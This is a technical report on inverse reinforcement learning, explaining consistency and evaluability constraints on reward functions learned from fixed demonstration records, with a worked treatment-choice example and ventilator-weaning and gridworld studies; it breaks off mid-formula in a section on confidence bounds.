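# Consistency and Evaluability Constraints on Reward Functions Learned from Demonstrations

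## Why demonstrations leave many reward functions possible

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the goals of an agent, such as a driver, an animal or the staff of a hospital, from a record of its behaviour. A reward function represents these goals by assigning a number to each situation the agent can be in, with higher numbers for better situations. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out the set of all reward functions that make a given behaviour optimal and found that this set is large, a difficulty that has occupied the field since.

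One could copy the demonstrated behaviour without learning a reward function, but copied behaviour generalises poorly to new situations. Traffic on a motorway is different every time, for example, so replaying a good driver's movements would not work. Writing the reward function by hand is also hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. These difficulties motivate learning a reward function from demonstrations and narrowing the set of candidates. Consistency and evaluability are two constraints that narrow this set when the only evidence is a fixed collection of records.

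### Decisions, rewards and features

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy maps every state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A deterministic policy never randomises.

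*Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, 2020) applies this model to intensive care, where clinicians must decide when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. The state is a list of 32 entries for each patient and hour, including age, ventilator settings and vital signs. The two actions are ventilator on and ventilator off, so a policy is a complete protocol for weaning patients.

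The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. The ventilator study used γ = 0.9 with hourly steps, so a penalty ten hours away counts about 35% as much as the same penalty now. A γ below 1 also keeps the total finite when rewards continue forever. For example, one point per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. The value of a policy is the discounted total reward it collects, averaged over chance outcomes.

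Most work on the two constraints assumes that the reward is linear in features. A feature φ_i is a measurable aspect of a state, such as whether the car has just hit another one, and a weight w_i gives its importance:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

In the ventilator study, the three features are penalties for more than 48 hours on the machine, for having to put the breathing tube back in, and for abnormal vital signs while the patient is off the machine. Clinicians can agree on such a list fairly easily, but they differ over the weights w, which determine how the risks are traded against one another.

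Linearity pays off at once. Abbeel and Ng write the value of a policy as

E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)] = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ.

The weights are the same at every step and for every random outcome, so they factor out of both the sum and the average. This leaves μ, the average discounted total of each feature under the policy, which Abbeel and Ng named the policy's feature expectations. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on anyone's goals, which are represented entirely by w. Given μ, scoring the policy under any proposed reward takes k multiplications. But two policies with the same μ have the same value under every w, even if they treat people very differently in ways that no feature records.

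### A choice among three treatments

Later sections reuse the following example, which is invented for this report, as are its numbers. A clinician makes a single decision among treatments A, B and C, which are scored on two desirable features, say relief of symptoms and freedom from side effects. With only one decision there is nothing to discount, so a treatment's feature expectations are its average scores, which are (4, 1) for A, (3, 3) for B and (1, 4) for C.

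If the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, then w₂ = 1 − w₁, and w₁ alone determines the reward. Treatment A is worth 4w₁ + (1 − w₁) = 1 + 3w₁. Treatment B is worth 3 for any weights, and C is worth w₁ + 4(1 − w₁) = 4 − 3w₁. A is at least as good as B when 1 + 3w₁ ≥ 3, or w₁ ≥ 2/3. C is at least as good as B when 4 − 3w₁ ≥ 3, or w₁ ≤ 1/3. B is best when w₁ is between 1/3 and 2/3.

| Treatment | Feature expectations | Value | Best when | Share of clinicians' choices |
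|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 1 + 3w₁ | w₁ ≥ 2/3 | 45% |
| B | (3, 3) | 3 | 1/3 ≤ w₁ ≤ 2/3 | 10% |
| C | (1, 4) | 4 − 3w₁ | w₁ ≤ 1/3 | 45% |

The last column shows the demonstrated behaviour. Each of the two lopsided treatments is the choice of 45% of the clinicians, and the remaining 10% choose the balanced one. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data, here a mixture of the clinicians' policies. Abbeel and Ng show that if one policy is chosen at random at the start and followed throughout, the mixture's feature expectations μ are the weighted average of those of the separate policies. For relief this gives 0.45 × 4 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.55, and the sum for side effects is the same, so μ_b = (2.55, 2.55).

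### The shape of what policies can achieve

A few terms from geometry help in picturing the general case. A straight line across a sheet of paper divides it into two half-spaces, each of which includes the line. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. A polytope is a region of limited size where finitely many half-spaces overlap. On paper, it is a triangle or another convex polygon. A cone is a set that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. On paper, a convex cone typically looks like a wedge that widens without end from its tip at the origin. A convex cone bounded by flat faces through the origin is a polyhedral cone.

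Treatments A, B and C form a triangle when plotted with relief on one axis and freedom from side effects on the other. A hospital can reach any point in the triangle, but none outside it, by mixing the treatments in different shares. The clinicians' μ_b lies just inside the long edge from A to C.

Longer decision problems have the same structure in more dimensions. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the finest possible set of features, with one for every pair of state and action. They prove that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, the smallest convex set containing those of the deterministic policies. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that the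 corners of this polytope are exactly the deterministic policies. For coarser features, *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) shows that the vectors of totals that policies can reach also form a polytope spanned by deterministic policies, though some of those policies may lie in its interior. The number of corners is finite but can be very large. With two actions in each of twenty states, there are 2²⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million.

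Each reward defines a direction w on such a polytope, and the best policy is the point farthest in that direction. Finding it is a linear programme, the maximisation of a linear function over a region with flat sides. If a ruler held at right angles to w slides outwards across the triangle, the last point it touches is a corner, unless it is parallel to the edge it reaches last, in which case it touches that whole edge at once. At w = (2/3, 1/3), for instance, A and B are both worth 3, and so is every mixture of the two. The long edge from A to C is optimal only if the weights are equal and both negative, which would mean counting relief and freedom from side effects as harms.

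### Behaviour fits many rewards at once

Inferring a reward function from a policy is ambiguous, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) traces the ambiguity to three sources. The simplest is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then receives the same reward and is therefore optimal, so no amount of observed behaviour can rule this reward function out. The same is true of a reward that is constant at every step.

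The choice of units also leaves many reward functions possible. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies every policy's value by ten, so the policies' ranking stays the same. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it everywhere, does not change which policies are optimal in any environment. They regard this ambiguity as harmless because the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) over four states represent the same incentives in different units.

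Fixing the scale of the weights removes some of the ambiguity. Prasad and colleagues require the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1, which excludes the zero vector and keeps only one of any set of weight vectors that differ by a positive scale factor. This kind of rule can still allow flat rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, normalise in a similar way and point out that a reward spread evenly over all states and actions still passes every test of fit. A solver may well return it. This cannot happen in the three-treatment example, because only w = 0, which the rule excludes, gives A, B and C the same value.

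The remaining ambiguity is serious because different goals can share a best policy. Suppose every clinician had chosen B. Any w₁ from 1/3 to 2/3 would explain this perfectly. That is a third of the whole range, and ten thousand more records of B would not shrink it. On a graph of value against w₁, each treatment is a straight line, and the best achievable value follows whichever line is highest. It falls from 4 to 3, stays level where B is best, then rises to 4 again. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general result that, under linear weights, the best achievable value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the weights. Each linear piece belongs to one policy and covers a range of weights.

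Plotted in terms of both weights, the same range appears as a wedge. B is at least as good as A when 2w₂ ≥ w₁, and at least as good as C when 2w₁ ≥ w₂. Each inequality describes a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin, and their intersection is a polyhedral cone. The line w₁ + w₂ = 1 intersects this cone in the segment from w₁ = 1/3 to w₁ = 2/3. Kim and colleagues likewise define the feasible reward set of an optimal expert as a cone of rewards restricted by a normalisation.

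Infinitely many rewards fit the demonstrations, however many more of the same kind are collected, as *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) points out for inverse reinforcement learning in general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) finds that this ambiguity is usually unproblematic in the environment where the behaviour took place, but too great to guarantee that a learned reward carries over to a new one. For example, a fourth treatment with scores (5, 1) would be worth 1 + 4w₁. Someone who had settled on w₁ = 0.4 would stay with B, while someone who had settled on w₁ = 0.6 would switch, even though both weights fit a record of nothing but B equally well.

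Real demonstrators, however, may not be optimal under any permitted reward. The clinicians in the example do not all choose B. Their mixture of treatments is worth 2.55 for every w₁, while the best treatment is always worth at least 3, so no permitted weights make their practice optimal. Geometrically, μ_b is an interior point of the triangle, and an interior point is optimal only under the zero reward. Requiring exact optimality can thus leave too many rewards or none. Later definitions of the feasible set, including those of Lazzati and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, therefore let the expert fall short of the optimum by a stated amount.

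### When the data cannot grow

Further experiments can reduce the ambiguity. Amin and Singh show that an observer who can freely choose the dynamics of the agent's environments needs only a few environments to recover the reward up to its units. Other researchers add demonstrations from more experts or ask people for feedback. All of these approaches require collecting more data.

Often the only data available is batch data, a fixed set of recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions, to which nothing can be added. A hospital cannot just try a new protocol for weaning patients off ventilators for a month to see what happens, since a patient taken off too early may need the tube again, and one left on too long risks infection. Recording what clinicians already do is easier. Prasad and colleagues write that experiments are also risky and records easy to collect in education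 and finance, and Lazzati and colleagues say the same of helicopter control and driving.

With a simulator, one can estimate a policy's feature expectations by running it many times. With a batch of records, only μ_b is that easy to estimate, as a plain average over the records. Estimates for any other policy have to rely on the cases where clinicians happened to act as that policy would have, a task known as off-policy evaluation. In the example, 45 of every hundred records bear on A and only ten on B, so an estimate for B uses much less data. The problem is worse for sequences of decisions. If a protocol agrees with the clinicians nine times in ten, independently from hour to hour, it agrees with an entire twenty-hour record only about 12% of the time. A reward function may therefore fit the demonstrations well and still lead to a policy that can't be evaluated reliably from the batch.

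Prasad and colleagues responded by imposing two constraints on the reward. The consistency constraint keeps the reward weights under which the demonstrated behaviour does nearly as well as the best possible policy. It comes from *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018), and Prasad and colleagues adapted it to batch data. They also added the evaluability constraint, which keeps the reward weights whose best policy one can assess with confidence from the data already collected.

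## The consistency constraint and the case for it

Suppose a designer wants patients off ventilators sooner and writes a reward that only penalises hours on the machine. The best protocol under this reward takes every patient off at once. Clinicians don't do that, so they score very badly. It is more likely that the designer forgot that a patient who comes off too early may need the tube again than that the clinicians are doing their job badly.

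Prasad and colleagues make this argument for batch data in general. They assume that the records come from experts with "biased but reasonable" policies. If a proposed reward leads to behaviour far from the record, they think it more likely that the designer left out an important constraint than that the designer wanted the difference. The consistency constraint is a test based on this judgement.

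The argument depends on which of two mistakes is more likely, so it can fail. Prasad and colleagues note that clinicians tend to be cautious in judging whether a patient is ready to breathe alone, which prolongs stays in intensive care and raises costs. A reward that weighed these effects correctly might make current practice look poor, and a strict test would then reject the right reward. Still, it seems plausible that trained staff who see the results of their decisions every day know more than a three-feature formula captures. The argument also requires only that they be within some stated distance of optimal, and the size of that distance is the main choice in applying the constraint.

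### Inequalities for an optimal expert

The constraint comes from the set of all rewards that make an observed policy exactly optimal, which Ng and Russell described in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the set's inequalities from the Bellman optimality condition, which says that a policy is optimal exactly when an agent cannot gain by departing from it for one step and then returning to it.

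Let V(s) be the value that the expert collects from state s onwards. If the reward depends only on the current state, the agent receives R(s) whatever it does next, so R(s) drops out of the comparison between actions. Only the value of the next state matters:

Σ P(s′ | s, expert's action) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a.

V also depends on the reward. Write P for the matrix of next-state probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a for the same matrix when the agent always takes action a. Then V = R + γPV, which rearranges to V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. Substituting this into the comparison gives

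(P − P_a)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every action a.

The environment and the expert's policy determine every term to the left of R, so the inequalities are linear in the unknown rewards. There is one inequality for each state and each action the expert does not take in that state.

Suppose an agent can stay in its current room or switch to the other, and the expert stays in room 1 and leaves room 2 for room 1. Room 1 is then worth R₁/(1 − γ) and room 2 is worth R₂ + γR₁/(1 − γ). The inequalities require room 1 to be worth at least as much as room 2, which simplifies to R₁ ≥ R₂. The expert's behaviour therefore constrains the order of the two rewards but not the size of the difference. Ng and Russell chose, from the rewards that satisfy the inequalities, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from its alternatives.

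Later work calls this set the feasible reward set. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) contrasts Ng and Russell's implicit description, which serves to check a given reward, with an explicit one, published by Metelli and colleagues in 2021, which produces feasible rewards. The explicit description starts with any number V(s) for each state and any non-negative penalty for each action that the expert never takes. With discounting, the reward for an action is V(s), minus γ times the expected V of the next state, minus the penalty if there is one. Each of the expert's actions is then worth V(s), and any other action is worth V(s) minus its penalty. With twenty states, two actions and an expert who never randomises, there are twenty free values and twenty free penalties. There are also forty rewards to set, so the feasible set has as many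 dimensions as the space of all rewards.

### A tolerance for imperfect experts

Huang and colleagues relaxed the requirement of optimality. They assume that under the true weights the expert's value is at most ε below the best possible value. Their consistent set contains all weights w for which

w·μ_b ≥ w·μ − ε, for the feature expectations μ of every policy.

We can rewrite this as w·(μ − μ_b) ≤ ε. For any one policy, μ − μ_b is a fixed vector, so the weights that satisfy the inequality form a half-space. The excluded weights are those under which that policy would beat the experts by more than ε. The boundary lies at a distance of ε/|μ − μ_b| from the origin, so the more a policy differs from the experts' own, the more weights it can exclude.

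In the three-treatment example, treatment A differs from current practice by (4, 1) − (2.55, 2.55) = (1.45, −1.55). Treatment A therefore excludes weights with 1.45w₁ − 1.55w₂ > ε, which value relief so highly that giving everyone A would improve on current practice by more than ε. Treatment C excludes the mirror image of this region.

The consistent set is what remains after every policy has removed its share. It is convex, since if w and w′ both satisfy an inequality, any weighted average of them does too:

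(tw + (1 − t)w′)·(μ − μ_b) = t w·(μ − μ_b) + (1 − t) w′·(μ − μ_b) ≤ ε.

This holds for each policy separately and hence for all of them together. There are infinitely many policies, but the inequality for a mixture of policies is an average of their inequalities, so it is enough to check the corners of the polytope of policies. Testing a single w requires only the best policy for w, which has the largest w·μ. If that policy doesn't beat the experts by more than ε, no other policy does.

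The tolerance ε is measured in units of value. In the example, B is worth 3 and current practice is worth 2.55. If ε is below the difference of 0.45, no permitted weights are consistent. At ε = 0.45, the consistent weights are those under which B is best, with w₁ from 1/3 to 2/3. At ε = 1.45, all permitted weights are consistent, because no treatment is worth more than 4, which is 1.45 above current practice.

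A fixed amount also makes the test depend on the scale of the weights. Halving all the weights halves the gap between the experts and the best policy, so any reward passes once its weights are small enough. Huang and colleagues restrict each weight to the range from −1 to 1, which leaves these small rewards in the set. A rule that fixes the total size of the weights, such as the one in the example, excludes them.

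### Normal cones

When ε = 0, every boundary passes through the origin, and the consistent set is the normal cone at the experts' point μ_b. This cone contains every direction w in which no achievable point lies farther out than μ_b. For an expert who always chooses B, it is the wedge between w₂ = w₁/2 and w₂ = 2w₁. For a point in the middle of the edge from A to B, it is a single ray perpendicular to that edge. At an interior point, such as the clinicians' μ_b, it contains only the origin.

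Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which directions make up the cone when every state-action pair has its own reward. Some directions correspond to assigning an arbitrary number to each state, adding it to the reward on leaving that state, and subtracting the next state's discounted number on arrival there. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel except for the one at the start, so the change doesn't favor any policy over another. Other directions lower the reward of actions the expert never takes, and the expert stays optimal however far those rewards are lowered.

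They also allow for rules the expert must obey, such as a cap on how often an action may occur. A binding rule cuts off part of the polytope and adds directions to the cone. In one example, an expert chooses between two actions with true rewards 0 and 2 and also gets a bonus for variety. A rule limits the better action to three quarters of the time, and the expert takes it exactly that often. An observer who doesn't know about the rule infers that the actions' rewards differ by about 1.1. If the model includes the rule, any difference of at least 1.1 fits, including the true difference of 2.

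This matters for the argument from forgotten constraints, because the constraint missing from the model may be one that limited the experts. If clinicians ration a treatment because the pharmacy is short of it, their restraint will look like a preference in a model that omits the shortage. Their behaviour will then look poor under the true reward, and the consistency test will treat that as evidence against the reward.

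### From a difference to a ratio

Huang and colleagues mention a variant in which the expert achieves at least a fraction 1 − ε of the best value, provided that values are positive. Prasad and colleagues developed this variant into the form they apply to batch data. They wanted a relative limit because the values they estimate vary widely in size. An absolute limit of 1 would treat a rise from 100 to 101 the same as a rise from 1 to 2, although only the second would double the value of current practice.

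Starting from w·μ_b ≥ (1 − ε) w·μ and writing Δ_c for 1/(1 − ε), one gets a lower bound of 1/Δ_c on the experts' share of the best value. Prasad and colleagues add the mirror-image upper bound:

1/Δ_c ≤ (w·μ_b)/(w·μ) ≤ Δ_c.

Here μ belongs to the best policy for w, and Δ_c is at least 1. With Δ_c = 1.25, the experts must achieve at least 80% of the best policy's value. Multiplying w by a positive number scales both values equally, so a reward function can't satisfy the constraint just by making the rewards small.

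Prasad and colleagues describe the two bounds as guardrails. They want the learned policy to perform about as well as the recorded one, and they count a deviation in either direction as equally acceptable. But with an exact solver the upper bound does nothing. The experts' behaviour is itself one of the possible policies, or a mixture of them, so the best policy is worth at least as much:

w·μ ≥ w·μ_b, hence (w·μ_b)/(w·μ) ≤ 1 ≤ Δ_c.

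Only the lower bound can exclude a reward. The exact form of the ratio test therefore still depends on the assumption that the experts are nearly optimal, even though Prasad and colleagues present the symmetric version as an alternative to such an assumption.

In practice, weights can fail the upper bound because a solver may return a poor policy or the data may give a poor estimate of a good one. Suppose w₁ = 0.5, so that B is best and worth 3, but its few records happen to give an estimate of 2. The ratio is then 2.55/2 = 1.275, and a test with Δ_c = 1.25 rejects the weights. Nothing is wrong with the reward here, so the rejection is a useful warning about the calculation but is not evidence about what the experts value.

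The ratio also requires positive values. If the best policy is worth −2 and the experts' policy −3, the ratio is 1.5, as though the experts had outperformed the best policy. Prasad and colleagues avoid this in a test problem by adding a constant to the reward. The constant also moves the ratio closer to 1, which makes the test easier to pass.

In the example, Δ_c = 1.25 limits the value of the best treatment to 1.25 × 2.55 = 3.1875. Treatment B is always within this limit. Treatment A is within it when 1 + 3w₁ ≤ 3.1875, or w₁ ≤ 0.729, and treatment C is within it when 4 − 3w₁ ≤ 3.1875, or w₁ ≥ 0.271. The consistent values of w₁ therefore run from 0.271 to 0.729.

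| Δ_c | Highest value allowed for the best treatment | Consistent w₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 2.805 | none |
| 1.18 | 3.009 | 0.330 to 0.670 |
| 1.25 | 3.1875 | 0.271 to 0.729 |
| 1.40 | 3.570 | 0.143 to 0.857 |
| 1.57 | 4.004 | 0 to 1 |

The change from "none" to a third of the range happens abruptly, at Δ_c = 3/2.55, or about 1.176. Prasad and colleagues advise setting Δ_c according to one's confidence in the data, with a larger value for severely biased experts. They give no formula, and the example suggests that a small error in choosing Δ_c can change the result considerably.

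An earlier version of the definition was much stricter. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, the preprint of the same work, required

w·μ_b/|1 + ε| ≤ w·μ ≤ w·μ_b/|1 − ε|, for every policy.

Read literally, this requires even the worst policy to do nearly as well as the experts. With ε = 0.2, every treatment in the example must have a value between 2.125 and 3.1875, which restricts w₁ to between 0.375 and 0.625. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 fail because C has a low value under them, although a poor alternative is not evidence against the experts. The algorithm in the preprint checks only the best policy, so the definition published in 2020 makes the formula match the algorithm.

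### One set for each expert

Oddly, the consistent interval in the example is centred on weights that make B the best treatment, even though nine clinicians in ten choose A or C. At w₁ = 0.9, 45% of the clinicians choose the best treatment, but the test rejects these weights because the other 55% bring down the average. Prasad and colleagues compare rewards with average behaviour. They acknowledge that care providers may differ in skill or even in their goals, but leave modelling these differences to future work.

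Huang and colleagues had already proposed a way to treat experts separately. Each expert i has its own environment and tolerance ε_i, but all experts share the same reward weights. Each expert yields a consistent set, and the combined set is the intersection of these sets.

Different environments are useful because they offer different alternatives to the chosen option. Suppose everyone at one hospital chooses B from the original three treatments, which with zero tolerance leaves w₁ between 1/3 and 2/3. A second hospital also has a treatment with scores (5, 1), worth 1 + 4w₁, and its clinicians still all choose B. If w₁ were above 1/2, the added treatment would be worth more than B, so the two hospitals together narrow the range to between 1/3 and 1/2.

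Huang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They placed a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right, and did not tell the learner what penalty, if any, passing either would bring. Expert A had practised with only the blue block and moved right, away from it. Expert B had practised with only the yellow block and also moved right, towards it. The learner guarded against the worst reward consistent with the demonstrations. From expert A alone, it kept to a narrow strip and avoided both blocks. With expert B added, it ranged farther right and passed the yellow block, because expert B's demonstrations had ruled out rewards that made that block dangerous.

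Within a single environment, a separate consistency set for each expert is stricter than one pooled set. If every expert is within ε of optimal under some reward, so is their average, but the average can be within ε even when some experts are not. In the example with Δ_c = 1.25, the clinicians who choose A are consistent with w₁ of at least 0.467, those who choose B with w₁ from 0.083 to 0.917, and those who choose C with w₁ of at most 0.533. The intersection runs from 0.467 to 0.533, about a seventh of the width of the pooled interval. When Δ_c is below 1.2, the intersection is empty.

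How to interpret this depends on why the clinicians disagree. If they share a goal and some of them execute it badly, the intersection gives a more precise answer from the same data. If they have different goals, there is no common reward, and a loose tolerance produces a compromise that perhaps none of them would endorse. Pooling the data hides an empty intersection, which is at least a hint that the clinicians don't share a goal or that the tolerances are too tight.

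### Declaring how far each demonstrator falls short

Kim and colleagues (May 2026) study the case where demonstrators share a goal but none is optimal. They give each demonstrator k a declared limit ε_k on how far that person's policy falls short of the best, and intersect the resulting sets of reward functions. They represent policies by occupancy measures, scaled to sum to 1, and require the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and sum to 1.

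They also replace the enormous list of policies with a short linear programme. A reward r belongs to the combined set exactly when there is some function v over states with

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), for every state s and action a, and

(1 − γ)v₀ − r·d_k ≤ ε_k, for every demonstrator k,

where v₀ is the average of v over starting states and d_k is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Any v that satisfies the upper line is at least as large as the best achievable value in every state. If even this overestimate exceeds a demonstrator's value by no more than ε_k, the true optimum does too. Conversely, the best achievable values themselves satisfy the upper line, so no reward that should pass gets lost. With twenty states and two actions, forty inequalities and one more per demonstrator do the work of over a million deterministic policies. The price is that one has to know the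 transition probabilities.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set of consistent rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks the set if and only if some reward in the set would make the newcomer fall short by more than the declared amount. They also show that a declared shortfall below α/Z is sufficient. Here α is the share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs that no previous demonstrator visited, and Z is the number of pairs already visited. The reason is that a reward spread evenly over the visited pairs, and zero elsewhere, makes all previous demonstrators optimal but leaves the newcomer short by exactly α/Z, so the new constraint rules it out.

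A smaller set is useful only if it narrows towards the right rewards. Kim and colleagues measure this by the worst shortfall of the truly optimal policy under any reward left in the set, assuming the declared limits are correct. One of their bounds covers demonstrators who come close to optimal behaviour, alone or in combination. It limits the worst shortfall to the distance between some mixture of demonstrators and the optimal policy, plus that mixture's average declared shortfall.

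Their more surprising bound holds even if no demonstrator is near the optimum. In the treatment example, suppose the true w₁ is 0.6, so that B is best and worth 3. One clinician always gives A, worth 2.8, and another always gives C, worth 2.2. We know that the first falls short of the best treatment by at most 0.3 and the second by at most 0.9. The first limit implies w₁ ≥ 0.567 and the second implies w₁ ≤ 0.633. B is the best treatment for every w₁ in this interval, although neither clinician ever used it.

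The general proof depends on the same kind of squeeze. Take a wrong reward r̃, under which the optimal policy d* falls short by more than δ. Suppose there is a correct reward r′ under which some demonstrator d_k falls short by at least ε_k − δ, so that the declared limit is nearly exact. Suppose also that moving from r′ to r̃ increases the optimal policy's lead over this demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under r̃ is the sum of three parts:

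shortfall of d* under r̃ + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − d_k) + shortfall of d_k under r′ > δ + 0 + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k.

This exceeds the declared limit, so r̃ is not in the set. If every wrong reward is ruled out this way by at least one demonstrator, the worst shortfall is at most δ. The result depends heavily on tight limits. If we knew only that the clinician who gives C falls short by at most 2, the interval would extend to 0.833 and include weights under which A is best.

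### Tests with demonstrators who each know a little

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and twenty shortcut portals. In one arrangement, the k-th demonstrator knew the first k portals, so demonstration quality rose with k and the twentieth demonstrator knew every portal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal and took the best route that didn't use the others. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories of 40 steps, with a declared shortfall of 0.1.

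The baseline was maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes people choose better actions exponentially more often and finds the reward that makes the records most probable. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the learned reward, averaged over twenty random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
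|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge | Intersection of sets | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasing knowledge | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Intersection of sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The results for one portal each are the most interesting because none of those demonstrators performed well. Maximum entropy barely improved because it treats frequent behaviour as a sign of high reward, and these demonstrators mostly walked past useful portals. Kim and colleagues prove that correcting this weakness can take an arbitrarily large amount of good data, since enough bad demonstrators can outweigh one that is nearly optimal. In the intersection, however, a bad demonstrator with a valid but loose limit excludes very few reward functions.

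However, a flat reward would get a perfect score of zero on the measure in the table. Kim and colleagues avoid flat rewards by picking the reward in the set that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline policy they assume to be bad. This gives their method information that maximum entropy doesn't get, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the constraints. The simple α/Z condition can't explain the gains, because with 400 possible starting cells, Z is at least 400 and the threshold is at most 0.0025, far below the declared 0.1.

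The baseline matters even more in their other experiment, which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each question required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking powers. Each of five artificial demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training the model on 2,000 tasks, Kim and colleagues checked how often it preferred the right answer to one with a single wrong tool. Their method did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, while maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. But the baseline answers had "unknown" in place of every tool, so subtracting them from the demonstrations cancels the lines that the demonstrators got wrong. Real data would rarely include such examples of failure.

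Outside such experiments, someone also has to supply the limits. When the true values are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and gradually tightening them while monitoring the learned policy's performance. A hospital that can't test new policies would have to estimate that performance from the same fixed records.

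## The evaluability constraint and the case for it

Fixed records are much better evidence about some policies than about others. Suppose the best protocol under a proposed reward takes every patient off the ventilator after exactly twelve hours, and only three patients in the records came off at that point. The hospital would have to judge the protocol from three outcomes. It may be excellent, but nobody could responsibly adopt it on that evidence, and the hospital can't try it out to get more.

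Prasad and colleagues therefore treat a reward as usable only if the existing records are enough to assess the policy it produces. Earlier methods started from a given reward and looked for a policy that was, with high confidence, better than current practice. Prasad and colleagues instead ask which rewards make high-confidence improvement possible at all.

This argument is about evidence, so it applies whatever the designer's true goals are. It is most persuasive when the designer is undecided. A designer who would accept any weight on relief between 0.5 and 0.8 gives up little by choosing one whose best treatment is common in the archive. But if the designer has a firm view, they end up with a different reward from the one they wanted, for a reason unrelated to their values.

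The size of the archive matters less than one might expect. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy only requires data along the path that policy would follow. The same archive can therefore be ample for one reward and nearly useless for another, so the test has to be applied to each reward's own best policy.

### Reweighting the records

Suppose the archive in the three-treatment example holds 200 records, with 90 for treatment A, 20 for B and 90 for C. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each record has exactly the average scores of its treatment.

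Importance sampling estimates the value of giving everyone A by reweighting these records. Each record's weight is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the clinicians took it. A record of A gets a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.22, and records of B and C get 0. The 90 records of A therefore represent 90/0.45 = 200 patients, and the weighted average over the whole archive is the estimated value of A.

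With a sequence of decisions, the ratios multiply. Prasad and colleagues use a variant called per-decision importance sampling to estimate a policy's feature expectations:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_t γ^t ρ_t φ(s_t), where ρ_t = Π_{i ≤ t} π(a_i | s_i)/π_b(a_i | s_i).

Here N is the number of trajectories, π is the new policy and π_b is the behaviour policy. The product for hour t includes only the decisions up to that hour. Matsson (2025) explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that a reward at one step doesn't depend on later actions, so one can drop their ratios to reduce the noise.

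The product has to include the ratios from earlier steps. Suppose the new protocol would take a patient off the machine in the first hour, but the clinicians waited. The patient's condition in the second hour is then not a result of the protocol, even if the clinicians' next action agrees with it. The 2019 preprint gives only the ratio for the current step, and using that ratio alone would count this patient as evidence for the protocol. The published version gives the full product.

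Importance sampling also rests on two assumptions, which Matsson sets out. The clinicians must sometimes take each action that the new policy would take, and no unrecorded factor may influence both their choices and the outcomes. Nobody can check the second assumption statistically. If clinicians gave A mainly to patients who looked likely to recover anyway, and didn't record why, A will look better than it is, and more records will make the estimate more precise without removing the bias. A test of evaluability measures chance error and can't detect this bias.

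### A lower bound on the value

Prasad and colleagues turn the estimate into a cautious one with the empirical Bernstein inequality, which they take from Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*. Let V̂_n be the value estimate from trajectory n alone, and V̄ the average of all N estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's true value is at least

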